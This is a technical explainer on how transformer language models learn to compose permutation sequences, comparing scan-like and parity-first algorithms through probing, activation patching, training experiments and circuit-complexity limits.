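Each layer could in principle also triple the window by merging three windows, though this takes a lot of resources for S5. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which points are connected in graphs of diameter up to 3^L, but no larger. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) finds that L layers of attention can cover on the order of 2^(L−1) to 3^(L−1) steps in a chain of reasoning, depending on how the steps are arranged in the text.

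Li and colleagues describe the growth as roughly exponential but do not estimate its rate, so their description does not establish that windows double at each layer. Windows that grow by a factor of only 1.47 per layer would cover 100 updates in 12 layers. Doubling would take seven layers, leaving five for other work, and a model might also spread a single merge over two layers. Exponential growth does rule out adding one update per layer, and it fits poorly with the mixed method, whose growth becomes linear after layer 5.

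### Fixed reach or fixed blocks?

Even if windows do double, they can be arranged in more than one way. In the scan of Hillis and Steele, every position reaches back by the same distance, so after round 3 position 99 holds the product of updates 92 to 99. A network could instead divide the sequence into fixed blocks, with positions 0 and 1 in the first block, 2 and 3 in the second, and so on. In the next round, neighbouring blocks join into blocks of four, then of eight. Each position holds the product from the start of its block up to itself. When two blocks join, every position in the right half multiplies the product held at the left half's last position onto the front of its own.

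Both schemes take seven rounds for 100 updates. After each round, they have also completed exactly the same states, s_0 to s_(2^l − 1), so a state probe would give the same curve for both. Prefix patching can tell them apart, because the first update reaches position 99 by different routes. The shortest prefix that restores the final answer ends at these positions:

| After round | Fixed reach | Fixed blocks |
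|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 31 |
| 6 | 35 | 63 |
| 7 | 99 | 99 |

With fixed reach, position 99 depends after round l on itself and on every 2^l-th position before it. Only the earliest of these has a0 in its window. After round 5, the positions are 99, 67, 35 and 3, so the restored prefix has to extend only to position 3. With fixed blocks, they are 99, 95, 63 and 31.

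The rule Li and colleagues give for AA is the one with fixed reach. But they also say that s_t depends on position t/2 one layer earlier and on position t/4 the layer before that. For t = 99, those positions would be roughly 50 and 25, whereas their rule gives 35 and 3. The two descriptions agree only when the number of updates is a power of two or slightly less. At other lengths, the boundary they report, which moves out steadily with depth, fits fixed blocks better than fixed reach.

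The exact positions that matter in the deletion experiment could also show which scheme a model uses, or whether it uses a mixture. The widening gaps support either scheme, because both predict that the important positions lie about 2^l places apart.

### Does a position really hold a window product?

The most distinctive feature of AA is that later positions hold the products of recent updates before the last round. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state and its parity, but not these products. Their patching experiments show that the influence of a0 has moved from one position to another, but not that the network has multiplied a0 with its neighbours. A model could, for example, gather several updates at one position and multiply them only later.

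It is not obvious how the network would multiply permutations in S5. A full lookup table would need 14,400 hidden units, and each feedforward sublayer of Pythia-160M has only 3,072, so if the model merges two S5 products in one layer, it must use something more compact. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) shows that this is possible by constructing a feedforward network that joins fixed blocks to multiply 2^L group elements in L layers. The number of hidden units per product grows as |G|^(3/2), where |G| is the size of the group. For S5 that is about 1,300 times some constant. The construction shows that suitable weights exist in a network without attention, but not that Pythia has learned them.

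A direct test would replace one window product with another and check for a specific new answer. In the cup example, position 5 holds a4a5 = r²f after round 1. Suppose we overwrite it with the activation for a window whose product is f, taken from the same position in an unrelated sequence. The final product should then be

(a0a1a2a3) · f · (a6a7) = r²f · f · r²f = rf,

so the row should change from ACB to CBA. It should also make no difference whether the new window consists of e and f or of r² and rf, because both pairs have the product f. If the outcome did depend on the pair, the position would be holding something other than the product, such as the two updates side by side.

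The patching in the original paper is a weaker version of this test. It copies activations from a sequence that differs only in its first update, and the expected result is the answer to that sequence. Any representation of the updates that the model can use would pass. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that swaps unrelated window products in a transformer trained on permutations.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) traces merges more closely on a different task, finding a path between two points of a graph. The researchers hypothesize that the activations for each point encode the set of points reachable from it within a certain number of steps, and that each layer merges these sets. They reconstruct the computation for individual inputs and accept the explanation only if an unbroken chain of merges links every point on the path to the model's final position. They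 also check whether each merge combines the largest sets available at that layer. The same analysis on permutations would give the share of inputs on which a scan accounts for the answer.

The closest experiment on permutations used recurrent networks, which read one update at a time and carry a memory forward. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained such networks on A5 and examined them at a stage when they tracked the places of only two of the five objects. They swapped the relevant part of the memory between two sequences. This part had three dimensions in four networks and seven in two. The researchers could state in advance that the network's later predictions should follow the other sequence's two objects, and 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions over the next 50 updates did. However, the swapped memory held part of a state rather than a window product, which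 a recurrent network doesn't need.

### Clues from models that learn only part of the task

Zhang and Li also trained transformers on sequences of 100 permutations, but with only four layers and about 3 million parameters. None learned the full task. On A5 they did no better than chance at later positions, and on S5 they learned only the parity. One model, trained on the 24 permutations of four objects for five million steps, reached 75% accuracy only on the first nine updates. Four layers could compose 16 updates if each layer doubled the number covered, so a lack of layers does not fully explain the failure.

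This shows that transformers trained on this task don't always learn a scan. It neither contradicts nor replicates the results with 12 layers.

The answers such models get right may still be a clue to their method, because only some kinds of partial information can be merged. Suppose a model tracks only cup A. This works one update at a time, since if A is in place 2 and the next update swaps places 2 and 3, A is now in place 3. But suppose the model has to merge two windows, and has computed only that the first moves a cup from place 1 to place 2 and the second moves a cup from place 1 to place 3. That isn't enough to determine where a cup that starts in place 1 ends up, because that depends on what the second window does to the cup in place 2. Parities can be merged, because the parity of the combined window depends only on the parities of the two windows.

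Zhang and Li prove a general version. If the summaries of two windows are always enough to compute the summary of the two together, then the permutations with the same summary as the identity, which changes nothing, must form a *normal* subgroup. S5 has only three normal subgroups, so the summary must contain the whole permutation, only its parity, or nothing, while A5 has only two, which leaves the whole permutation or nothing.

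The recurrent networks often passed through stages that broke this rule, such as tracking two objects out of five. Every partial solution that Zhang and Li found in their survey of standard transformers obeyed it. We would expect this if transformers merge windows, but it is weak evidence, because a model can also find the parity by counting odd updates without merging anything. Past the short stretch where their four-layer models were exact, shuffling the earlier updates barely changed the predictions, which suggests counting. Zhang and Li do not claim that the architecture forces the difference, and they found an exception in a transformer that feeds information from earlier positions back into the model.

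## At which layer can the state be read from the activations?

The layer at which a state can be read depends on how many updates the state includes. In the models that Li and colleagues trained, a linear probe can read the first few states from the activations after the early layers, but later states only from deeper in the network. The number of readable states grows roughly exponentially with depth, as it would in a scan. But a network that isn't a transformer can produce almost the same growth, so the growth alone doesn't show that a model uses a scan.

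### The curve a scan predicts

If each layer doubles the number of updates combined, a model processing 100 updates has computed 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 percent of the states after layers 1 through 6, and all of them after layer 7. If each layer applies only one more update, the share of computed states grows by one percentage point per layer.

A probe would score higher than this, because it also guesses some unfinished states correctly. On S3 a guess is right one time in six, so with 16 states finished we expect 16 + 84/6 = 30 correct answers out of 100. The expected accuracies are:

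| After layer | Doubling, S3 | Doubling, S5 | One update per layer, S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 2.8% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 4.8% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 23.3% | 8.8% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 43.3% | 32.6% | 21.7% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 64.3% | 22.5% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 23.3% |

On S3 the two methods are hard to tell apart for the first three layers. To compare growth rates, we first have to correct the accuracy for lucky guesses by computing (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

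### What Li and colleagues measured

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and tested it on held-out sequences. On both S3 and S5, probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially with layer depth in AA and PAA models alike, although the two differ in the layer at which parity becomes readable. Every model that showed the AA pattern in the probing experiments also showed it in the patching experiments, and vice versa.

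An average accuracy of 30% over all states could mean that the probe reads a few states perfectly or that it reads all of them with low accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore also broke down the S3 results by sequence length, from 5 to 100 updates. The probe could read the final state of short sequences after early layers, and the length of the sequences it could read grew exponentially with depth. This breakdown is better evidence for merging than the average, because it links depth directly to the number of updates.

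They plot these results but do not work out how many layers one doubling takes. If the model covers 100 updates at a steady rate using all 12 layers, each doubling takes about 1.8 layers. Each takes fewer if the model finishes earlier or needs some layers for other work.

### An unreadable state can hide a useful partial result

In the cup example, position 7 holds the window product e after round 2 of the scan, but the row at that moment is ACB. A probe for the row has to fail here, even though the position holds the product needed for the next merge.

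When the updates are uniformly random, a window that omits even one of them gives no information about the state. The best possible guess from that window is right one time in six on S3 and one time in 120 on S5, and a better probe can't improve on this. So when a probe fails at an early layer, the model may already have done part of the computation.

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) studies a related task in which models read a list of arrows connecting 16 nodes in a cycle, then name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. The researchers probed for every node along the path at the position just before the answer. In an ordinary 32-layer transformer that had learned the task, none of the nodes after the start was readable in the first 25 layers on four-hop questions. The three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable only between layers 26 and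 30.

A probe for nodes cannot show whether the earlier layers prepared partial results, such as a table of two-hop jumps, or did very little. One of the looped transformers in the same study answered eight-hop questions correctly even though the intermediate nodes, at hops 2 to 7, never became readable.

The state may also be present in a form that a linear probe misses. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this on parity and on a bracket-counting task with a small neural network as the probe. It was at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe at the layers where the answer becomes readable, and about six points more accurate at one earlier layer.

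### Probing for window products

Nobody seems to have published the obvious next experiment, which is to train probes on the window products themselves in transformers that compose permutations. The closest experiments test for partial results in other tasks. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses sentences from an artificial grammar, whose hidden variables generate the text through a tree. Probes could read the deepest of these variables beyond the middle layer in both 6-layer and 12-layer models.

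For permutations, one would train a probe to read the product of the last two updates, another for the last three, and so on, at each position and layer. This could also separate fixed reach from fixed blocks, which give identical curves for the state. At position 6, the probes should find these products:

| After round | Fixed reach | Fixed blocks | One update per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a5a6 | a6 | a6 |
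| 2 | a3a4a5a6 | a4a5a6 | a6 |
| 3 | s_6 | s_6 | a6 |

A state probe would fail at this position after the first two rounds in all three cases.

The probe should be linear here too. If a position stored two updates without combining them, a linear probe could only add a score for each, and no such sum gives the right product for every pair in S3, S5 or A5. Similarly, adding separate scores for two light switches can't determine whether exactly one of them is on.

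### Transformers compared with other networks

Jiang also trained several kinds of network on the same three tasks and probed each layer. The first task was running parity. The second was S3, with each update being one of two permutations, a swap or a three-object cycle. The third was bracket depth, the number of brackets currently open, with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. All the networks had four layers, and most had vectors of 128 numbers. The transformer, Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 had about 830,000 parameters each, and the LSTM had about 530,000. Jiang trained each network on 50,000 sequences of length 40, with four random seeds.

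These are the average probe accuracies after removing chance, so 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect:

| Task | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 10.6 | 39.4 | 65.9 | 99.9 |
| Parity | Mamba | 10.7 | 21.1 | 45.4 | 99.7 |
| Parity | LSTM | 10.0 | 14.0 | 20.3 | 100 |
| S3 | Transformer | 18.1 | 28.5 | 45.5 | 91.3 |
| S3 | Mamba | 16.6 | 30.3 | 55.5 | 99.6 |
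| S3 | Mamba-2 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 44.2 | 94.8 |
| S3 | LSTM | 13.9 | 19.2 | 26.3 | 100 |
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 81.1 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Bracket depth | LSTM | 73.2 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

Jiang concludes that on parity and S3, the state becomes readable gradually across the transformer's layers, but mainly at the last layer in Mamba and the recurrent networks. On bracket depth, the state can be read almost perfectly after one layer of the transformer, while the other models need more layers. This is plausible because bracket depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, and attention can collect such counts in a single step.

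The contrast is much weaker on S3. The transformer differs clearly from the LSTM, but its curve is almost the same as Mamba-2's, and Mamba scores higher from the second layer on. The GRU, another recurrent network, reached 84.1 after layer 3, far above the transformer. On parity the averages differ more, but individual transformers scored anywhere from 26.6 to 95.1 after layer 3. Jiang presents the pattern as an observation rather than a result, and used it to predict the curves for three new tasks, but all three predictions failed.

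We also can't infer much about a model's method from how its S3 score grows across layers. Between layers 1 and 4, the transformer's score grew fivefold, doubling every 1.3 layers. Mamba-2's score grew at nearly the same rate, although it carries a memory forward through the sequence instead of using attention.

Even the starting value is ambiguous. A score of 18.1 after layer 1 could mean that the transformer had fully computed about 7 of the 40 states. But a model that had computed only the parity of every state would score 20, because parity narrows six options to three. Only a breakdown by length, like the one Li and colleagues made, can distinguish these explanations.

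Training also matters. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, the model Li and colleagues mostly used, and the probe's accuracy on S3 peaked at 63.0% in the last of its 12 layers. Mamba-130M reached 78.7%, also in the last of its 24 layers. On parity, accuracy peaked at 97.4% for Pythia and 97.9% for Mamba, and on bracket depth at 98.8% and 99.0%. Li and colleagues used 18 times as many training sequences as Jiang, and their models tracked S3 almost perfectly over 100 updates.

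The training target also affects the curve. When Jiang trained transformers on bracket sequences to name the type of the innermost open bracket, a probe read that type with 96.1% accuracy after layer 3. When transformers were trained on the same sequences to predict nesting depth, the probe's accuracy for bracket type was 54.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Readable, needed and used

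Researchers often follow up a successful probe by deleting the direction it found and measuring how much the model's accuracy drops. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion replaces the activation h with h − (h · w)w. A large drop supposedly shows that the model needed the information, and a small drop supposedly shows that it did not.

Jiang mainly argues that deleting the direction a probe reads removes too little. Suppose a network stores the same yes-or-no value y in two places, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second place. Whether the network still works depends on which copy it was using, so neither outcome shows whether it needs y. In nearly every case Jiang tested, a probe retrained after the deletion was about as accurate as before.

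Jiang therefore repeated the deletion until new probes did little better than chance or the number of deleted directions reached a limit of 100. For the transformer on S3, this took about 96 of the 128 available directions. The model then lost 96.8% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 3.9% after deleting the same number of random directions. The main text reports a loss of at most 4.9% from deleting a single direction on S3 and parity, but an appendix gives an average of 32% for the transformer on parity. Because the parity figures conflict, the S3 comparison is safer.

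The criticism of single deletions is convincing, but the S3 result is less informative than it looks. Jiang made these deletions after the fourth and final layer, when little more than the output layer remained. The output layer is linear, so it can hardly answer correctly when no linear probe can read the state. The experiment shows that the model needs the finished state to answer, but not that it needs any partial result from earlier layers.

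Probes can read an intermediate result at a position even when the output doesn't use it from there. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained 10-layer transformers to find the digit at a given place when a number is written in another base. The textbook method first divides the number by a power of the base, and probes could read this quotient very accurately at the token that specifies the digit's place. They then replaced what the output positions read from that token with values from other examples. Changing the number or the base had no effect, but changing the digit's place switched 99.84% of the answers, so the output was using the place and not the quotient. Probes could also read much of the quotient in an untrained network, so a search for window products would need one for comparison.

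Conversely, a model may no longer use information that is still in its activations. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied looped transformers that follow a series of relations from one entity to the next. They replaced the activation for a relation that the model was about to apply with the activation for the same relation two passes later. The model skipped the relation, and only 9.4% of its steps were correct. Adding one fixed vector, which they had estimated at other positions, brought this back to 93.8%. That vector did not identify the relation, so the later activation must still have contained that information.

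### What a curve can rule out

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers on prefix products and applied the model's own output layer after every pass to read the states. On the group of all 24 permutations of four objects, the number of correct states grew linearly with the number of passes. Models trained with as many passes as updates solved one more state per pass, and those trained with half as many passes solved two more. Reading states from a transformer's layers therefore doesn't automatically produce exponential growth, so the exponential growth in Li and colleagues' models is evidence against a method that applies a fixed number of updates per layer.

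The timing of the computation is less certain than the shape of the curve. Zhang and colleagues point out that the pass at which an answer becomes readable is only the latest point at which the model can have finished computing it. The answer may have been present earlier in a form that the output layer could not decode. A probe has the same limitation, so even a curve that doubled exactly at every layer would not prove that each layer performs one merge.

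## Why do some models work out parity first?

A transformer can find the parity of a state by counting, but it must compose permutations to find the rest of the state. Models that use the parity-associative algorithm (PAA) find the parity in their early layers, which rules out half of the possible states, and then merge windows to find the correct state among those that remain. Li and colleagues have good evidence that these models compute parity first. Their explanation of why only some models learn PAA is weaker, since the order of the training data alone can change which method a model learns.

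### Parity needs only a count

Parities add, so if ε is 0 for an even permutation and 1 for an odd one, then

ε(s_t) = ε(a_0) + ε(a_1) + … + ε(a_t), modulo 2.

In the cup example, the swap f is odd and the three-cup cycle r is even. To find the parity of any state, we therefore only have to count the f's:

| Position | Update | Number of f's so far | Parity | Rows still possible | Actual row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
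| 0 | r | 0 | even | ABC, BCA, CAB | BCA |
| 1 | f | 1 | odd | ACB, BAC, CBA | CBA |
| 2 | r | 1 | odd | ACB, BAC, CBA | BAC |
| 3 | r | 1 | odd | ACB, BAC, CBA | ACB |
| 4 | f | 2 | even | ABC, BCA, CAB | CAB |
| 5 | r | 2 | even | ABC, BCA, CAB | ABC |
| 6 | f | 3 | odd | ACB, BAC, CBA | BAC |
| 7 | r | 3 | odd | ACB, BAC, CBA | ACB |

Moving all three f's to the front would change the final row from ACB to CBA, but not its parity.

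Attention suits this task because one head can draw on all earlier positions at once. But a head's weights always add up to 1, so if it attended only to odd updates and copied the same vector from each, its output would be the same for three odd updates as for four. The head can distinguish these counts if it also attends to a token at the start of the sequence, always giving it as much weight as one odd update. After k odd updates, that token's share is 1/(k+1), which identifies k, and a feedforward sublayer can turn k into "odd" or "even". However, the difference in share between neighbouring counts shrinks quickly, to only about 0.0004 between 50 and 51 odd updates.

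### Merging the rest

Li and colleagues sketch PAA as storing both the parity of s_t and the parity complement at each position. The complement starts as the update a_t, and in each round l it merges with the complement 2^(l−1) positions earlier, as in a scan.

For the cups, we can write every state as r^k or r^k f, with k equal to 0, 1 or 2. The f is there exactly when the state is odd, so k can serve as the complement. If two neighbouring windows have the numbers k1 and k2, the merged window has

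- k = k1 + k2 if the first window is even
- k = k1 − k2 if the first window is odd

modulo 3. The minus sign comes from the identity fr = r²f. For example, r² · rf = f, which has k = 0, but r²f · rf = r, which has k = 1. The first windows in these two products have the same k and differ only in parity.

So a model can't merge these complements without knowing the parity of the earlier window. A PAA model can compute this parity, since a window is odd exactly when the state at its end and the state just before its start have different parities. But it has to bring those two parities together at the right position, or keep a second copy of the parity in the complement. The model would then need parity for every merge, not just to discard candidates at the end.

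Parity also provides a much larger share of the information needed to identify a state on S3 than on S5. It provides one bit in both cases, but identifying a state takes about 2.6 bits on S3 and 6.9 on S5. A model that knows the parity still has three candidates on S3 and 60 on S5.

### How we know that parity comes first

When Li and colleagues broke down their S3 probe results by sequence length, the probes for PAA models assigned a probability of about one third to the correct final state from roughly the second layer. Knowing only the parity would give one third, whereas knowing only one cup's position would give one half. Separate probes for parity also succeed in early layers of PAA models, long before the state probes do.

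Prefix patching shows that the model uses this early parity. Suppose we replace the first update r in the cup example with rf, which changes the final state from r²f (ACB) to e (ABC). Once the model has computed parities, the last position holds the altered parity, so restoring the first few positions can bring back k = 2 but not the odd parity. This gives r², or CAB. The wrong-parity answers that PAA models gave in the patching experiments are of this kind. They begin at around layers 3 to 5, and restoring a prefix at an earlier layer still gives an answer with the original parity.

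The third piece of evidence comes from *parity heads*, attention heads that favour odd updates. Li and colleagues score each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gives odd updates significantly more attention, on average, than even ones. They use lengths of 5 to 80 for S3 and up to 50 for S5. These are the three highest scores in each model, averaged over 100 sequences, with layers numbered from 0:

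| Model | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAA on S3 | 90.1% (layer 1) | 86.4% (layer 1) | 67.1% (layer 0) |
| AA on S3 | 3.3% (layer 0) | 3.0% (layer 2) | 2.0% (layer 11) |
| PAA on S5 | 83.6% (layer 3) | 80.6% (layer 3) | 50.3% (layer 2) |
| AA on S5 | 5.9% (layer 0) | 3.8% (layer 0) | 3.2% (layer 0) |

The gap between the two types is very large, and the locations roughly fit the other experiments. The S3 heads are in the first two layers, after which a probe can read the parity. The S5 heads are one or two layers higher, within the range that patching indicates. Some heads cover only part of the sequence. In one PAA model, one head responds to odd updates in the middle and another to those near the end. The model could still compute the overall parity by finding the parity of each stretch and adding the results.

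However, an attention score doesn't show that the head is counting, or that the model depends on the head. Li and colleagues do not report the obvious test of switching off the parity heads to see whether the model loses the parity but keeps the complement.

### The shape of the finished states

Near the last layer of PAA models trained on S3, the six states form the corners of a triangular prism. The even states lie in one triangle and the odd states in the other, with each even state directly opposite an odd one. Li and colleagues found this shape in every PAA model they plotted, but which even state was opposite which odd state varied between models.

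The researchers suggest that each pairing may reflect a different set of *generators*, basic permutations that can be combined to produce all the others. In their example, swapping 1 and 2 turns every state into its partner, and a cycle of all three objects leads from one pair to the next. But we can't confirm this from the pairings, because even a random pairing would match some choice of generators. There are only six ways to pair three even states with three odd ones, and we can get all six by choosing one swap and applying it either before or after each even permutation.

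The results for S5 are less clean. Li and colleagues plotted the second-to-last layer of one PAA model in three dimensions. One axis separates the states by parity, and the other two separate them into four clusters by the place of object 1, with places 4 and 5 sharing a cluster. Parity and cluster together divide the 120 states into eight groups of 12 or 24. The model can distinguish all 120 states, so the rest of the information must lie in directions that the plot leaves out.

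In AA models, a linear probe can sometimes recover the parity only at the last layer, and sometimes not at all. The second case can occur even when a linear probe can recover the state itself, which determines the parity. For example, suppose the six states sit at the corners of a regular hexagon, with odd and even alternating. A linear probe can pick out each corner, because each lies furthest out in its own direction, but no straight line separates the three odd corners from the three even ones. This can happen only if the states are packed into few dimensions. If each state had a direction of its own, a probe for "odd" could add up the three odd directions.

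An AA model may therefore contain the parity information even when we can't read parity from it, because the model doesn't store parity as a separate linear feature. We would expect this if the model composes whole permutations.

### Two courses of training

Parity gives a model an easy way to lower its loss early in training. With random updates, a model with no information about the state has an average loss of ln 6 ≈ 1.79 per prediction on S3, and computing the parity lowers this to ln 3 ≈ 1.10. On S5 the loss falls from 4.79 to 4.09. A model that can count reliably gets this reduction at all 100 positions, whereas one that has learned only the first rounds of a scan improves only on the earliest states.

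Li and colleagues followed two Pythia models through training on S5. Both mastered progressively longer sequences rather than improving gradually at all lengths together. The PAA model first learned the parity of states over the full 100 updates, then the states themselves. The AA model learned parity and state at the same time. AA models also tend to converge faster and reach a lower loss, so learning parity first doesn't seem to help a model learn the rest of the state.

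A result about simpler networks suggests one reason why parity can come as a separate stage. *Sequential Group Composition* proves that two-layer networks starting from almost zero weights learn group products one *irreducible representation* at a time. A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements, and it is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. S3 has three irreducible representations. The first sends every element to 1, so it carries no information. The second is parity, written as +1 or −1. The third consists of 2×2 matrices that rotate and reflect a triangle. A two-layer network of this kind would therefore learn parity separately from everything else on S3.

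That does not fully explain PAA. The order in which these networks learn depends on how the group elements are encoded, so parity need not come first. The proof also does not cover transformers, and transformers can learn parity and state together, as AA models do.

The two types also fail differently on sequences longer than those in training. Li and colleagues define a *cutoff length* as the length at which accuracy drops below 98%, and find these relations on both S3 and S5:

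| Model | Parity cutoff compared with state cutoff | Performance on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|
| AA | Equal | Generally better |
| PAA | Parity cutoff is longer | Generally worse |

Accuracy falls steeply beyond about the training length. We would expect equal cutoffs for parity and state from a model without a separate parity stage. If its errors on S3 are spread evenly over the five wrong states, three-fifths of them also have the wrong parity, so parity accuracy drops below 98% when state accuracy drops below about 96.7%. Because the fall is steep, state accuracy drops below 98% and 96.7% at almost the same length.

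In a PAA model, the parity is still right when the complement starts to fail. Li and colleagues suspect that these models compute the complement with a brittle method, perhaps one that relies on memorization. This fits the differences they see between runs, but they haven't identified the method.

### What decides which method a model learns?

Li and colleagues compared their GPT-2 and Pythia models across up to 12 different orders of the training data. They also tried several kinds of preparation before the permutation task:

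| Starting point | Method learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained or from scratch | About half AA, half PAA |
| Pythia, pretrained on text | Usually AA |
| Pythia from scratch | Usually PAA |
| From scratch, first trained on topic-model documents | Always AA |
| From scratch, first trained to predict parity | PAA |
| Pretrained Pythia, then trained to predict parity | PAA |
| First trained on random S3 elements | No change in the proportions |
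| GPT-2 trained on gradually longer sequences | AA in 2 of 5 runs |

The researchers made these classifications from the cutoff lengths after 10,000 training steps, about 7% of a full run, not from probes or patching. They justify this by showing that the two types of model differ early in training.

Model size makes little difference, but architecture and starting weights matter a lot. Pythia differs from GPT-2 in how it encodes positions, in using separate weights for reading and writing tokens, and in running each layer's attention and feedforward sublayers in parallel. Because they run in parallel, the feedforward sublayer can't use what attention has copied in the same layer, so copying a window and then multiplying it takes two layers. Twelve layers would then allow only six doublings, enough for 64 updates, so a model that tracks 100 must sometimes merge more than two windows at once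 or combine them in another way. That might push Pythia toward working out what it can by counting, such as parity. But pretrained Pythia has the same architecture and usually learns AA, so architecture alone can't explain why some models work out parity first.

The effect of parity training is the easiest to understand, because a model that has already learned to output the parity of a sequence starts the full task with a working parity circuit. This training consistently switched pretrained Pythia from AA to PAA. That result is more telling than the one for Pythia trained from scratch, which usually learns PAA anyway. An extra loss term that made an early layer encode parity also led to PAA. When this term also required the layer to encode the current update, the models usually generalized better. Perhaps some PAA models do badly on longer sequences because they lose information about the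 updates while computing parity, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

The topic-model result is harder to explain. Li and colleagues generated documents of 100 S3 elements from four "topics", each of which makes certain elements more likely, and trained models to predict the next element. The order of the elements carries no information, so the best prediction depends only on how often each element has appeared. Models trained from scratch this way always went on to learn AA, although practice at counting might have been expected to encourage PAA. A second set of topics gave the same result. However, a model can recognize a topic from rough proportions, while parity requires an exact count. The control with random elements shows that having seen the tokens before is not enough to explain the result.

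The researchers expected that starting with short sequences would favour AA, because the parity shortcut might be less useful there. They trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 updates, then 25, 50 and 100. Two learned AA and three learned PAA, but GPT-2 models split about evenly without this schedule, so five runs could reveal only a very large effect. The methods diverged after training on 25 updates, when all five models were perfect at that length but only the AA models also handled 50.

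Pretraining on text favours AA on only some versions of the task. When Li and colleagues wrote the S3 updates as English instructions, pretrained Pythia showed the signs of PAA, with parity readable well before the state. In Pythia trained from scratch, parity and state became readable at similar rates, which is closer to AA, though the researchers weren't sure it was the same algorithm. They had found the reverse when each update was a single token. They suspect that the pretrained model can use its knowledge of English to solve the task in early layers. That might explain its speed, but not why it computes parity first.

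## Which updates can be composed in a fixed number of layers?

A transformer can find the parity of a state in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is, by counting the odd updates. On S3 it can find the whole state using two counts. The same approach works for every solvable group, because we can build these groups in steps from commutative ones. It fails for S5 and A5, and if a widely believed but unproven conjecture is true, no other method with a fixed number of layers would solve them at every length.

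### Two classes of circuits

Computer scientists study parallel computation with *Boolean circuits*, loop-free networks of simple gates that turn input bits into output bits. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling every input length takes a family of circuits, one per length. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

*TC0* is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates can take any number of inputs, and they include threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. In *NC1*, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

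Parity is in TC0. For the updates r, f, r, r, f, r, f, r from the cup example, we give the circuit a 1 for each f and a 0 for each r, and build one threshold gate for each k from 1 to 8. The gates for 1, 2 and 3 output 1 and the gate for 4 outputs 0, so there are exactly three f's. A few more gates check whether the count is odd. A million updates would need a million threshold gates, but no more depth. Liu and colleagues cite a 1984 proof that without threshold gates, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can't compute parity unless they become enormous.

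A scan on S5 fits into NC1, because it takes about log2 n rounds and each merge needs only a fixed-size circuit. NC1 contains TC0, and most researchers believe it is larger, but nobody has proved it.

### The case against S5

The argument that a fixed number of layers isn't enough for S5 has three steps:

1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that its numbers have limited precision. The number of bits may grow only with the logarithm of the input length.
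2. The S5 word problem is *NC1-complete*. It is in NC1, and a very shallow circuit can carry out Barrington's rewriting of any other problem in NC1.
3. If such a transformer solved the S5 word problem at every length, TC0 circuits could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

Merrill and colleagues point out that nobody has unconditionally proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0, so the argument depends on the conjecture that the classes differ. Liu and colleagues prove a version of the result for every non-solvable machine and for transformers whose width grows at most polynomially with the length.

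The result applies to sequences that grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out a 12-layer transformer that composes 100 updates, or even 100,000, and it doesn't give the number of layers needed at any particular length. It also applies to models that are right on every input. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) considers average accuracy instead, and puts the best score of a shallow circuit on long random S5 sequences at 1/60, which a circuit reaches by computing the parity and guessing the rest. Zhang and Li's four-layer transformers, which learned only the parity on S5, got the same score.

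This limit depends on the updates being random. If nearly every update is the identity and no more than a fixed number change the state, a shallow circuit can be right almost all the time, even on S5. A story in which most sentences leave the state unchanged could therefore be much easier to track than we would expect from the word problem.

### Two counts are enough for S3

For the cups, we can find the state without merging any windows. We can treat the updates as moves by a walker on a ring of three squares, where r means "take a step" and f means "turn around". Each r adds 1 to the walker's position if an even number of f's came before it and subtracts 1 if an odd number did. If the final position is k, the state is r^k after an even number of f's and r^k f after an odd number.

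| Position | Update | f's so far | Contribution of r | Running sum | Sum modulo 3 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 | r |
| 1 | f | 1 | | 1 | 1 | rf |
| 2 | r | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | f |
| 3 | r | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | r²f |
| 4 | f | 2 | | −1 | 2 | r² |
| 5 | r | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | e |
| 6 | f | 3 | | 0 | 0 | f |
| 7 | r | 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 | r²f |

The states match the prefix products from the scan. The signs again come from the identity fr = r²f. Because r² is the inverse of r, each r changes direction once for every f before it.

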